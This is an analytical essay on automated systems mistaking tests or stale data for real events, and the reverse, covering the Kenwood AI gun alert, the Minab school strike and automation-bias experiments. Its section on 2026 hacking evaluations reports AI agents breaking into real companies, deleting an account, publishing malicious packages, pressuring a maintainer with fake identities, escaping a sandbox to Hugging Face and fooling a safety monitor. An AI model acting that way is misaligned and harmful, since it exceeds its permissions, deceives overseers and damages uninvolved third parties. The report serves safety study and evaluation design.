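Nasdaq sends test prices to data providers every day. In 2017, some providers, including Google and Bloomberg's parent company, published them as real (Bloomberg's *Nasdaq Stocks Show Wild Swings; Exchange Cites Third Parties* (2017)). Nasdaq blamed the providers, and Google blamed the partner that supplied its financial data.

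The sending time seems to have been the only sign that the prices were test data. Nasdaq's position, according to an account that MacSurfer carried, was that anything sent after 5:16 p.m. counted as a test. Such a rule works only if every recipient knows it and adjusts for days with unusual hours, which may be why the mistake happened on the eve of a holiday. A mark on each price would have been much harder to miss. So many identical prices should also have been a warning sign, as the random digits were in NORAD's false alarms of June 1980.

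Programs distributed the false prices, but nobody traded at them. The case shows that test data can leak into a channel people rely on, but not whether they would have caught the error in time. If the market had been open, automated trading systems might have acted on the prices before anybody noticed. James Angel, a finance professor at Georgetown University, told Bloomberg he was surprised such errors didn't happen more often.

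Two weeks earlier, on 21 June 2017, the USGS notification system processed an update to the recorded location of a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that struck Santa Barbara in 1925. The system's software misread the year as 2025 and sent out a notice, according to USGS's *Errata for Latest Earthquakes*. The Los Angeles Times's Quakebot, a program that writes stories from USGS notices, reported the earthquake as current, and an automated tweet announced it.

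Unlike the United story, this notice carried a date, but it was eight years in the future. According to the BBC's *California earthquake alarm sounded*, that date is why few other news organisations reacted. Quakebot apparently did not check the notice's date against the current date, which takes one line of code. The newspaper deleted the tweet and explained that the USGS notice had been wrong (TheWrap (2017)).

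### How much a correction can undo

These accidents began with a change of shift, a daily test and a list of popular articles, and did not require a missile crisis or a classified computer. The staff were doing routine work, which in several cases had gone smoothly many times before.

The harm generally grows with the time to correction, but the relationship is loose. In Hawaii, people spent up to 38 minutes believing that a missile might kill them, and a correction at 8:12 would have spared them most of that. The 1925 earthquake notice took about an hour to correct (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) but did very little damage, since hardly anyone believed it. United's shareholders lost money within minutes. The harm depends on how long people have to act on the false item before the correction reaches them, and that time can be much shorter on a trading screen than in a newsroom.

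Most of the effects were reversible. People came out of their shelters, websites restored the real prices and the newspaper deleted its tweet. Trust is harder to restore, and McGinnis warned that false alerts could endanger people later if they made the public doubt real ones. The clearest permanent loss fell on investors who had sold United's shares near $3. They could not get their shares back at that price because Nasdaq refused to cancel the trades, as the Los Angeles Times' *Tribune, Google trade blame in United Airlines stock fiasco* reported.

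## People acting on false AI detections and AI-made images

The programs that spread United's old bankruptcy story and Nasdaq's test prices passed on information that somebody had already produced. AI systems can also produce false information themselves. A detector can misclassify a real scene, much as the radar computer in Greenland did with the moon, or an image generator can make a convincing picture of something that never happened.

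False detections and AI-made images call for different checks. After a misclassification, the original camera picture still exists, so a second person can check the system's answer against it. Closer inspection may not expose a convincing AI-made image, so someone has to find out where it came from or go to the place it shows.

### The gun alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October 2025, an AI system flagged Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, as possibly armed, apparently because of a bag of Doritos. Police officers arrived as he was waiting for a lift home from Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. They pointed guns at him, handcuffed him and searched him, but found no weapon.

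The county's schools have used the system, from the company Omnilert, since 2023. It searches images from thousands of school cameras for anything that resembles a gun. Several people handled the alert in turn, according to the official timeline in Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) and Omnilert's account in BBC's *Armed police handcuff teen after AI mistakes crisp packet for gun*.

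- **7:04 p.m.** The software flagged Allen. Omnilert's own review team verified the picture and passed it to the school system's safety staff within seconds.
- **7:05 to 7:06.** Two school safety managers and a liaison officer from the county police reviewed the alert and cancelled it.
- **7:17.** The school's principal, Kate Smith, reported the alert to the police officer assigned to the school. He called the local precinct because it was after hours.
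- **7:23.** The first officers arrived, in response to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon.

The principal noticed the cancellation only after police told her they had cleared the school grounds. Maryland's inspector general for education found that she had opened the alert from a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the picture, The Baltimore Banner reported. The cancellation came as another text message, which someone zooming in on a video could easily overlook.

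She also had no formal part in the decision, because only the safety staff could validate or cancel an alert. Other school staff received alerts "for awareness purposes", but nothing prevented them from calling the police. Fifteen people received the Kenwood alert, including ten in the police department. One of the three people who had cancelled it worked with that department, but the published timeline does not show anyone at the precinct checking with that person before sending officers.

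In WMAR-2 News' *Body cam footage shows officers second guessing AI alert*, the school superintendent, Myriam Rogers, said the technology had worked as it was supposed to by signalling an alert for humans to review. She had a point, because fewer than 1 percent of the system's alerts had required a call to the police, so the school system must have expected false alarms, and its reviewers caught this one within two minutes. The same rate also means that an unreviewed alert was at least 99 percent likely to need no police response, yet the principal treated it as a much stronger sign than that.

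Still, "worked as intended" leaves out that Omnilert's reviewers had already verified the picture, so the first human check failed. It also leaves out that the system was set up to send unreviewed alerts to people who could act on them independently. The AI made an ordinary mistake, which became an armed response through a handover that was part of the system the county had chosen.

It is hard to say how bad the AI's mistake was. An Omnilert spokesman said the lighting and other problems with the image made the bag look like a gun. The inspector general concluded that the software had reacted to the position and angle of Allen's hand, not to the bag. Allen, who saw the picture, said it looked like a bag of chips, and Omnilert declined to release the picture, The Baltimore Banner reported. Several officers also thought it looked more like a bag, although they said so after a search had found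 no gun.

The inspector general rejected complaints of racial bias, saying the software does not consider race or gender. Allen's grandfather was not persuaded. The reasoning is incomplete because a detector that ignores race can still make more mistakes with some groups than with others. Only a comparison of error rates across groups would show whether this one does.

The inspector general recommended that the county review how many people receive alerts, train executive staff and police twice a year, and have everyone use Omnilert's app instead of text messages. The app could address the cause directly if it updated the original alert, so that anyone viewing the picture would see that reviewers had cancelled it. More training seems less certain to help. The district retrained its administrators that November, but police also searched another county school, Parkville High, after a false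 Omnilert alert on 7 November, according to the AI Incident Database.

Kenwood meets all four conditions for a precedent. It also resembles the Hawaii missile alert. Staff cancelled that alert within minutes, but the people who had already received it went on believing it.

### The Lancaster bridge and the Pentagon

Late on 3 December 2025, a magnitude 3.3 earthquake shook Lancashire, in north-west England. A picture then appeared on social media showing a railway bridge in Lancaster with part of its side collapsed. Network Rail, which runs Britain's tracks and bridges, learned of the picture at 12:30 a.m. and stopped trains over the bridge while engineers inspected it, according to Misbar (2025), a fact-checking site. The engineers found the bridge intact. The stoppage lasted about an hour and a half and delayed 32 passenger and freight trains, according to 1News' *Trains cancelled over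 AI manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025).

The picture was false, but it is less certain that AI made it. Two weeks later, the law firm CMS noted in *When a fake photo stops the trains* (2025) that the picture's origin was unverified and AI was only suspected. The OECD's incident monitor still classified the case as an AI incident in *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025). Its summary of the BBC's coverage mentions that a chatbot analysed the picture, but this is weak evidence that AI made it because chatbots can be wrong about where an image came from.

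Network Rail had reason to stop the trains even if it doubted the picture. In a written parliamentary answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Railways* (2025), the rail minister, Lord Hendy, said the company had treated the picture like any other unconfirmed report. If *p* is the probability that the bridge is damaged, *L* the harm from running trains over a damaged bridge and *C* the cost of a delay, stopping makes sense whenever *p* × *L* is greater than *C*. With invented figures of £50,000 for *C* and £50 million for *L*, stopping makes sense at any probability above one in a thousand. A picture from a stranger on the night of an earthquake could easily put the probability above that.

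The earthquake made the picture more believable, but it was not independent confirmation, because whoever made the picture was probably taking advantage of the earthquake. In the false attack at Moorestown in 1962, by contrast, the satellite that seemed to confirm the test tape appeared by coincidence.

The policy was sensible for one picture, but it would cause frequent delays if hoaxes were common, because anyone with an image generator could stop a railway line for an hour or more. Network Rail can't reduce those delays much by being more sceptical, since one of the pictures might be real. Quicker inspections would help more, using a camera on the bridge or staff nearby, for example.

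John Oxley, a columnist, argued in *How AI hoaxes could move markets* that a hoax that can stop trains could do more harm elsewhere. A smaller case had already occurred on 22 May 2023, when an apparently AI-made picture of black smoke beside a building spread on Twitter with claims that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. One account that shared it posed as a Bloomberg news feed and had the blue tick that many users still took as proof of identity. The S&P 500 index of American shares dipped by about 0.3 percent and recovered within minutes, after the local fire department said there had been no explosion.

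The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that the picture moved the market. The effect was tiny compared with the fall in United's shares in 2008. One likely reason is that people could check the claim quickly, since the Pentagon is in a busy suburb of Washington and thousands of people would have seen or heard an explosion there. People couldn't check the report of United's bankruptcy this way, because it concerned the company's finances.

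Both pictures are weaker precedents than Kenwood. They spread widely on social media, but no automated system presented them as verified, and people decided to stop the trains, following a rule for doubtful reports.

### Old targeting data and the school in Minab

In the gravest recent case, missiles struck the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran. The case involved neither a misclassified image nor an AI-generated one. Airwars (2026), a group that tracks civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

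On 11 March, The New York Times (2026) reported that an ongoing military investigation had found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data might have led to the strike. Reuters (2026) and The Washington Post (2026) reported much the same from their own sources. The Pentagon has not published its inquiry. CNN reported, in a story carried by KEYT, that Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East, received an independent investigation in April, and that an official said the later delay was because it needed further examination.

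Journalists have reconstructed how the data became outdated:

1. American intelligence had classified the site as a military facility years earlier.
2. By 2018, commercial satellite pictures showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch.
3. An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them, but in a system with no connection to the main military intelligence database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* describes this note, citing the Los Angeles Times.
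4. Officers at Central Command reportedly prepared the target's coordinates from the old record without checking it against current pictures, according to Just Security, a legal journal.

This is a faulty input under the definition that includes out-of-date data. Like the United bankruptcy story, the old record had once been accurate and nothing had replaced it.

A United Nations fact-finding mission concluded in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission also rejected the idea that missiles meant for a neighbouring base had hit the school by accident (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). This second finding is compatible with the outdated-data explanation, because a missile can hit exactly the building its operators chose even if the record describing that building is wrong.

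AI's role is much less clear. The Pentagon was using Palantir's Maven Smart System. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes it as software that combines satellite pictures, intercepted communications and other data into one view of the battlefield and suggests how to attack targets. The Decoder reports that Maven included Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

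Early on, officials told The New York Times that new technology was probably not to blame, and Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reported the same view from its sources. In September, American media reported that Pentagon investigators had listed overreliance on AI among the causes, along with poor intelligence and old imagery. The Chinese news site Phoenix summarised this reporting in *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026). Some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information about possible targets. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in the intelligence.

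The two accounts are consistent if the error came from outside the AI and people relied on the AI to catch it. That would be an unusual form of automation bias, because the staff would have been trusting the absence of a warning. A system that never checks the age of its data can't warn that the data is old, so the absence of a warning would not have been evidence that the data was current.

However, three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's target-development platform had displayed repeated alerts about outdated intelligence and that officers had ignored them for the sake of "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). The published accounts do not establish whether that platform was Maven. If it was, the reports conflict; otherwise, some staff could have bypassed the platform's alerts while others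 assumed that Maven would raise its own.

It is also unclear whether an AI system proposed the school as a target. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) says Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site, but this is second-hand. David Petraeus, a retired general, said that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human had made the final decision. Amnesty International USA noted that Anthropic's chief executive did not know whether, or how, the military had used the company's software to choose targets in Iran.

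The pace of the campaign probably made checking harder. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, which works out to about one every 86 seconds. Planners could have prepared many of these targets well in advance, so the rate does not show how long anyone spent on each one. But former officials told O'Connor that the AI systems had largely worked as programmed and that the people behind them may have been unable to keep up.

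Central Command has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026). This could be an improvement, since software can compare thousands of old records with new satellite pictures much faster than analysts can. But the software would not have found the 2019 note unless someone had connected it to the system that contained the note.

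Minab therefore meets the conditions about action and recurrence. It only partly meets the condition about documents, because the main evidence is an unpublished inquiry that anonymous officials have described. What Maven displayed about the school is not public, so it is unclear whether Minab meets the condition about the machine.

### Experiments on whether people correct AI errors

Experiments can show how often people correct a machine's errors, because the experimenter knows which outputs are wrong. Accidents come to light when nobody corrects the machine in time, so studying accidents alone misses the errors that people caught.

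Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn ran one of the largest experiments on automation bias for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft. Participants gave an answer, received advice from a human analyst or an AI system, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those who knew the most. A short training course might therefore not solve the problem, since it could move people from too little trust to too much. The participants were members of the public, so officers who identify aircraft for a living may behave differently.

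*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, describes two experiments with 558 people in total. Participants briefly saw pictures of people, decided which were enemies and which were civilians, and then heard a robot's opinion. The robot disagreed at random, so its disagreement carried no useful information. Participants still reversed their decision in 58 percent of the cases where the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and in 67 percent in the second. The task somewhat resembled the Patriot crew's in 2003, but the pictures disappeared before the robot gave its opinion, so participants could not look again. People who can recheck the evidence might defer less.

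Professionals also defer to AI, even with the evidence in front of them. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Twelve of the suggestions were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
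| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 45% |

Experience made almost no difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestion was right. When it was wrong, very experienced radiologists gave the right answer more than twice as often as inexperienced ones, but still in fewer than half of cases.

The practical effect depends on how often the AI is wrong. If its error rate is *e*, an inexperienced radiologist's overall accuracy is 0.80(1 − *e*) + 0.20*e*, which is 77 percent at an error rate of 5 percent and 62 percent at 30 percent. The formula assumes that people respond to wrong suggestions the same way no matter how rare they are. That may be too optimistic, because people who seldom see the AI fail have less reason to look for failures.

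Training in AI does not remove the effect. In 2025, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues published a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had already completed such training. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 73 percent on average, against 85 percent for the rest, and the gap was 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. The sample was small, and because every doctor received advice, the trial can't show whether they would have done better alone.

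People may also accept AI errors because correcting them takes effort. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Jacob Beck and colleagues had 2,784 people review an AI system's suggestions in an image-labelling task. Participants accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct the errors they flagged. A reviewer at Central Command who doubted a target would presumably also have created work for somebody. The study also found that participants who started out sceptical of AI found errors more reliably than those who liked it.

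Other experiments have found that people trust AI too little. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Nikhil Agarwal and colleagues gave professional radiologists an AI system's predictions about chest X-rays. The predictions did not improve the radiologists' diagnoses on average, partly because they gave the AI's information too little weight compared with their own. They also treated its prediction as independent of their own reading, though both came from the same X-ray, so they could underrate the AI and still give too much weight to its agreement with them.

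*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Ethan Goh and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through difficult cases, some with GPT-4 and some with only their usual reference sources. Doctors with GPT-4 scored 76 percent and those without it scored 74 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-4 by itself scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it. The doctors who used it evidently failed to take much of its good advice, though some may not have known how to ask for it.

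Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to do better than either alone when the people were better than the AI at the task, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. One plausible explanation is that people who are good at a task can also tell when the machine is wrong.

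That would help explain what happened at Kenwood. The safety staff reviewed such pictures as part of their job and rejected this one in two minutes. The principal, who called for help, had much less practice and was looking at a video on her phone.

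## Real systems mistaken for a simulation

The police at Kenwood High School searched for a gun that did not exist. In 2026, several AI agents made the opposite mistake, a real-as-test error, when they broke into the computers of real companies during hacking tests against invented ones.

The risk is much older than AI agents. On the morning of 11 September 2001, Boston's air traffic control centre telephoned the military's north-eastern air defence sector about a hijacked aircraft heading for New York. The person who answered asked, "Is this real-world or exercise?" The caller said it was not an exercise, and the staff began to respond. According to the 9/11 Commission's report (2004), NORAD had scheduled an exercise simulating a bomber attack for that day. The commission concluded that the exercise had, if anything, sped up the response, because extra staff were on duty.

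Nobody in that exchange acted on a false belief, so it does not meet the condition about action. It does show that people who expect an exercise may doubt a real report, a risk that NORAD's announced test of March 1980 also carried. The staff settled the question in seconds by asking someone who knew. Most of the AI agents had nobody to ask, and their testers had already told them the wrong answer.

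### Hacking tests with a live internet connection

Before releasing a model, AI developers measure how well it can hack. In a common test called capture the flag, the tester hides a piece of secret information (the flag) in an invented company's network, and the model has to break in and find it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, used tests built by a company called Irregular. The models were told in their prompt that they were in a simulation without internet access, but the test machines had a live connection because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

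Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that in six of 141,006 reviewed test runs, Claude models had got into the systems of three real organisations. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, involving one more run, and a search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as serious.

- **Claude Opus 4.7** was attacking an invented company whose name matched the web address of a real one. In four separate runs it failed to find the flag, came across the real company online and attacked that instead. It reached several hundred rows of the company's data and, in one run, deleted a user's account.
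- **Claude Mythos 5** published harmful software on PyPI, the public registry from which most Python software is installed. Fifteen outside systems ran it, and the model used one company's leaked credentials to enter a database.
- **An internal research model** lost its target when the test machine shut down after 24 hours. It went looking for the target and broke into an unrelated company's system, but stopped after recognising the company's name.
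- **An early version of Claude Opus 4.6** accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to abandon the task eight times, but the command for doing so did not work, and it broke into a third party's machine.

The matching name did so much damage because the prompt had falsely told the model that it had no internet access. From that statement, the model could validly infer that any website it could reach was part of the exercise. In November 1979, NORAD's computers had treated a simulated attack as real because it had no test label. Anthropic's prompt had the opposite effect, since it made real websites appear to be part of a test.

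Opus 4.7 thought that its target was a real company. When researchers later paused the run and asked, it said so in 89 percent of its answers. In 75 percent of its answers to another question, it said it had permission to be there, usually because it supposed that the company had made an arrangement with the organisers. This still counts as a real-as-test error, because the model took a real system for part of a test, but a more realistic simulation would not have prevented it.

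Other developers soon reported similar intrusions. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 4 August that one of its models had attacked a real website whose address matched the name of an invented target. The Star's *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reported that Meta's model had also broken into another company's systems, and that an Irregular spokesperson called the cause the "exact same evaluation-environment issue". In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had entered three companies' systems in May, and said the model had stopped each time it worked out that the company was real. Willison (2026), a programmer, keeps a dated list of these incidents.

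Irregular ran the tests in all these cases, so the cases are not independent evidence that testing environments often let models reach real systems. They are better evidence of how models behave when a simulated exercise does let them reach real systems, because four companies had trained their models separately and models from all four attacked those systems.

### The AI Security Institute's tests

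On the same day as OpenAI's disclosure, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described a different kind of failure. AISI had deliberately given agents internet access so they could download tools, as a human attacker would. Its *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In ten of the runs, AISI found 19 actions that went beyond the test and reached the live internet.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get harmful code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the project's maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it thought harm had been narrowly avoided in several cases.

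AISI had told the agents which simulated networks to attack, but not what they could do with the open internet. Some prompts also contained mistakes that led the agent to think the task couldn't be solved within its limits. The mistakes can't fully explain the misbehavior, because agents also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

AISI could not establish when the agents understood that their actions were real. NeuralTrust, a security company, quotes a passage from the technical report in which the model reasoned that GitHub, the site hosting the project, was "genuinely real". The model carried on anyway. An extract that Willison reproduces suggests that the agent also wrongly believed the project was connected to its task. Like Opus 4.7, the model may therefore have known that the site was real and still thought the project was a fair target.

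### Why the two rates cannot be compared

Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500, while ten in 122 is about 8 percent, a rate nearly 2,000 times as high. This difference does not show that AISI's tests were 2,000 times as dangerous, or that Anthropic's models were that much safer when Anthropic ran them.

| | Anthropic's July review | AISI's runs |
|---|---|---|
| Which runs | All those in which Claude could have reached the internet | One exercise on two simulated networks |
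| Internet access | Open by mistake in the runs that went wrong | Open on purpose in every run |
| What counted | A model got into a real organisation's systems | Any action beyond the test, even a failed one |
| Runs that counted | 6 of 141,006 | 10 of 122 |

Anthropic's total includes a great many runs in which the model may never have had a reason to look beyond its target. Its count also leaves out failed attempts, which made up most of AISI's count. Under AISI's definition, Anthropic's figure would have been the same or higher.

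AISI's rate also depends on which models it tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of the ten runs to Mythos 5, which AISI had run 43 times, a rate of 21 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for the other one, out of 35 runs, and the other five models had none in a combined 44 runs. Without Mythos 5, AISI's rate would have been a little over 1 percent.

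The ten runs were also not independent of one another. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts that later agents found and used. In its single bad run, GPT-5.6 Sol used access that another developer's agent had left behind. Some of the ten runs might have gone as intended if AISI had done them one at a time and cleaned up in between.

### Operational failure, or a model that should have noticed?

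In July, Anthropic judged that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' training. It had told the models there was no internet. Hacking tests often include realistic details, so a realistic target did not prove that anything was wrong. The models pursued only the task they had been set, and the incidents would not have happened if the environment had been isolated.

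Anthropic withdrew much of this in September. It now thought it should not have made strong claims about what Claude believed from what Claude had written. Its researchers had re-examined the transcripts, rerun the models from chosen points with altered evidence, and questioned them partway through. The researchers were most worried about Mythos 5.

Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". It then convinced itself that the internet was not real, partly because of the date. The computers' clocks correctly showed 2026, but the model took this as proof that somebody had staged the scene.

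The researchers showed each piece of output from the run separately to fresh copies of Mythos 5, which judged that 79 percent of it came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly recognised evidence of real systems only three times, in about 1 percent of its actions.

This comparison is less damning than it looks, because the copies saw the evidence without the background, and the testers' assurance that the network was simulated was a good reason to doubt any single sign that it was real. If the assurance made the chance of a real connection 1 in 1,000, and each new sign was ten times as likely on the real internet as in a simulation, then the odds of a real connection after *n* independent signs are 10^*n* to 999. The probability is about 1 percent after one sign, 9 percent after two, 50 percent after three and 91 percent after four.

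These numbers are invented, and a good simulation could fake several signs at once. But Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions and never systematically tested whether the internet was real. Shortly after it settled on its plan, it acknowledged a possible effect on the real world in as many as 88 percent of its answers to the researchers' questions. By the time it published the package, that figure had fallen close to zero, even though it had taken hundreds more actions on the live internet.

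Other experiments suggest that the model's stated belief was not what was driving its behaviour.

- When the researchers added signs of a real connection just before the model committed to its plan, the share of reruns in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 percent to 88 percent. It went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of reruns.
- The model admitted possible harm in 13 percent of its answers to ordinary questions, but in 27 percent when it was told that its operators would not read the answer.
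- A reminder of the task's limits stopped it 90 percent of the time if the reminder came immediately before the action. Three turns earlier, the same reminder worked only 40 percent of the time.

Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet reliably deterred it, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of reruns.

Anthropic also examined the model's internal activity and found hints of doubts that the model had not written down. The company considers this evidence weak, and the tools it used can produce false explanations.

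A simpler objection to what Mythos 5 did does not depend on what it believed. The researchers asked for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5 percent. When they asked why, in that case, it was continuing, it lowered its estimate to 1 or 2 percent. Network Rail stopped its trains over a doubtful picture because even a small chance of a broken bridge mattered more than a delay. Abandoning a test does very little harm, so even a 1 percent chance of attacking a stranger was a good reason to stop.

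The operational explanation fits the other models better. Opus 4.7 had misunderstood what it was permitted to do, and further proof that the company was real barely changed its behavior. It touched the company's system in 69 percent of reruns. That share fell to 23 percent when a notice on the system said that access was not permitted, and to zero when the operator gave an explicit instruction.

The research model did at least investigate whether the internet was real, writing about 50,000 tokens (roughly, pieces of words) on the question, but it wrongly concluded that it was in a complete replica. Its decision to stop may have been lucky, since it stopped in only 5.5 percent of reruns from that point. But when the researchers gave it a way to end the task without a penalty, it always used that option within four turns of losing its target. The early Opus 4.6 had also been trying to leave.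 A working exit might therefore have prevented two of the four incidents, whether or not the models believed the internet was real.

So all four incidents required the open connection, but it excuses Mythos 5 much less than the others. Anthropic was assessing its own products, and METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, has agreed to investigate. The September assessment was more critical of Anthropic than the July one, which counts in its favour.

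Anthropic could not trace Mythos 5's behaviour to a single cause. Training probably contributed, because much of it takes place in simulated environments, where "this is only a simulation" is usually correct. A model that learns to assume this will be wrong when it is using the real internet. Anthropic had also dropped some training exercises that rewarded a model for accepting that a task was impossible, partly because it suspected they made the model lazy. It now considers dropping them a mistake.

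Anthropic replayed the Mythos 5 run to an AI monitor that looks for dangerous behaviour. The monitor flagged only about 1 percent of the actions, apparently because it accepted the model's repeated false statements that nothing was real. When Anthropic removed those statements, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

### Hugging Face, where the agents broke out

The best-known incident of that summer had a different cause. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents got out of an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the attack on 21 July, which prompted Anthropic to search its own records.

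The Claude models had used a connection that was already open, whereas OpenAI's agents had to break through a barrier, which they could hardly have done without detecting it. Willison explained the attack in July as an attempt to get the test's solutions. He also quotes the cryptographer Matthew Green, who wrote that agents in separate environments had left instructions for one another in a shared store of software packages.

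Mistaking a real system for a test is a poor explanation for this. An agent looking for help with its test needs information from outside the test, so a simulated Hugging Face would probably not have been much use.

Anthropic tested its own models in a simplified simulation of the attack. None of its eight released models attacked the simulated Hugging Face. A version of Claude Opus 4.8 that the company had trained to cheat for higher scores did so in 38 percent of runs. The result is only indirect evidence about OpenAI's agents, but it fits the view that they were chasing a score. Telling such agents more clearly which systems are real would do little to stop them, and might even help them.

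### How well models recognise a test

*Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Joe Needham and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models can tell tests from ordinary use by giving them a mixture of test material and real conversations. The score is the chance that a model or person rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92.

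More recent figures come from OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, which asked GPT-5.2 to label complete transcripts as tests or real use. The model mislabelled 5.38 percent of about 300,000 real conversations as tests. It correctly labelled between 98.9 and 100 percent of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test.

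Because real conversations vastly outnumber tests, even a 5 percent error rate could make most of a model's "test" labels wrong. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 is a test. Out of 100,000 conversations, the model would correctly identify nearly all of the 100 tests, but it would also label about 5,000 real conversations as tests. Fewer than 2 percent of its "test" labels would be right.

The problem is probably smaller than that in practice. Many of the mislabelled conversations came from users who were informally trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork, which does look like a test. GPT-5.2 was also answering a direct question. Without being asked, it wrote that somebody was testing its alignment in only 0.018 percent of real conversations, about one in 5,600. However, these were chats, and an agent working alone for 30 hours has much more time to form a wrong idea and act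 on it.

How a model behaves when it thinks it is in a test is harder to predict, because it may behave better if it thinks somebody is grading it, or worse if it thinks nothing is at stake. OpenAI has warned of a related problem in real use, where a model may misbehave if it wrongly believes nobody is monitoring it.

It is hard to tell whether newer models have improved. When Anthropic recreated the conditions of the hacking incidents in a simulation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Claude Mythos 5.1. The two newer models did so only after writing, correctly, that their surroundings were fake. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagree about whether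 its successors behave better because of their training or because they recognise the tests.

More realistic tests would help to settle this. To make theirs, Williams and colleagues took real conversations and had the model write the next reply. GPT-5.2 labelled 5.12 percent of these as tests, almost the same share as for real use. But if a model can't tell tests from real use, it may also mistake real use for a test, and a model that does harm when it believes it is in a simulation will then sometimes harm real people. Training it to recognise simulations more accurately would reduce that risk. Training it to behave as though its surroundings might be real would reduce the risk further, though some tests would be abandoned as a result.

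## Does the record support the concern about AI?

People who worry about AI in military systems often begin with Stanislav Petrov. An early example, *The critical human element in the machine age of warfare* (2017) from the Washington think tank CNAS, argues that an officer who simply trusted the Soviet warning system in September 1983 might have let a nuclear war begin, and that armed forces should remember this as they adopt AI.

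One officer's recollections are a thin basis for such a conclusion. The wider record allows a better argument, in five steps:

1. Automated systems have repeatedly presented tests, faults or old information as real events, and people or machines have acted on them.
2. The causes are common in complex automated systems and not peculiar to the equipment involved.
3. AI-assisted decisions share those causes.
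4. The checks that caught past errors may work less well with AI.
5. Similar failures are therefore likely with AI, and some of them could be grave.

Someone could accept that AI shares the old causes of error and still reject the conclusion, because AI might also be good at catching the errors.

### Brown and Sagan on the missile alarms

People disagree about what the mistakes show, though nobody seriously disputes that they happened. Officers rejected every false American missile warning before anyone fired a missile, which could be evidence of a safe system or of good luck.

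Harold Brown, the defense secretary, thought the system was safe, though his confidence wavered. After the alarm of November 1979, he told President Carter in the memorandum Odom passed on that the system "corrects errors before they cascade in a dangerous way". The June 1980 alarms shook him because nobody could blame them on a badly run test. In a memorandum of 7 June, later declassified by the US Department of Defense, he called the situation "very serious" and wrote that his confidence in the computers had weakened further. Within a week, he was recommending a firmer answer to questions about the alarms, which was that human safeguards would catch every false alert, whatever its cause, and that there was "no chance" that anyone would take an irretrievable step because of ambiguous computer data.

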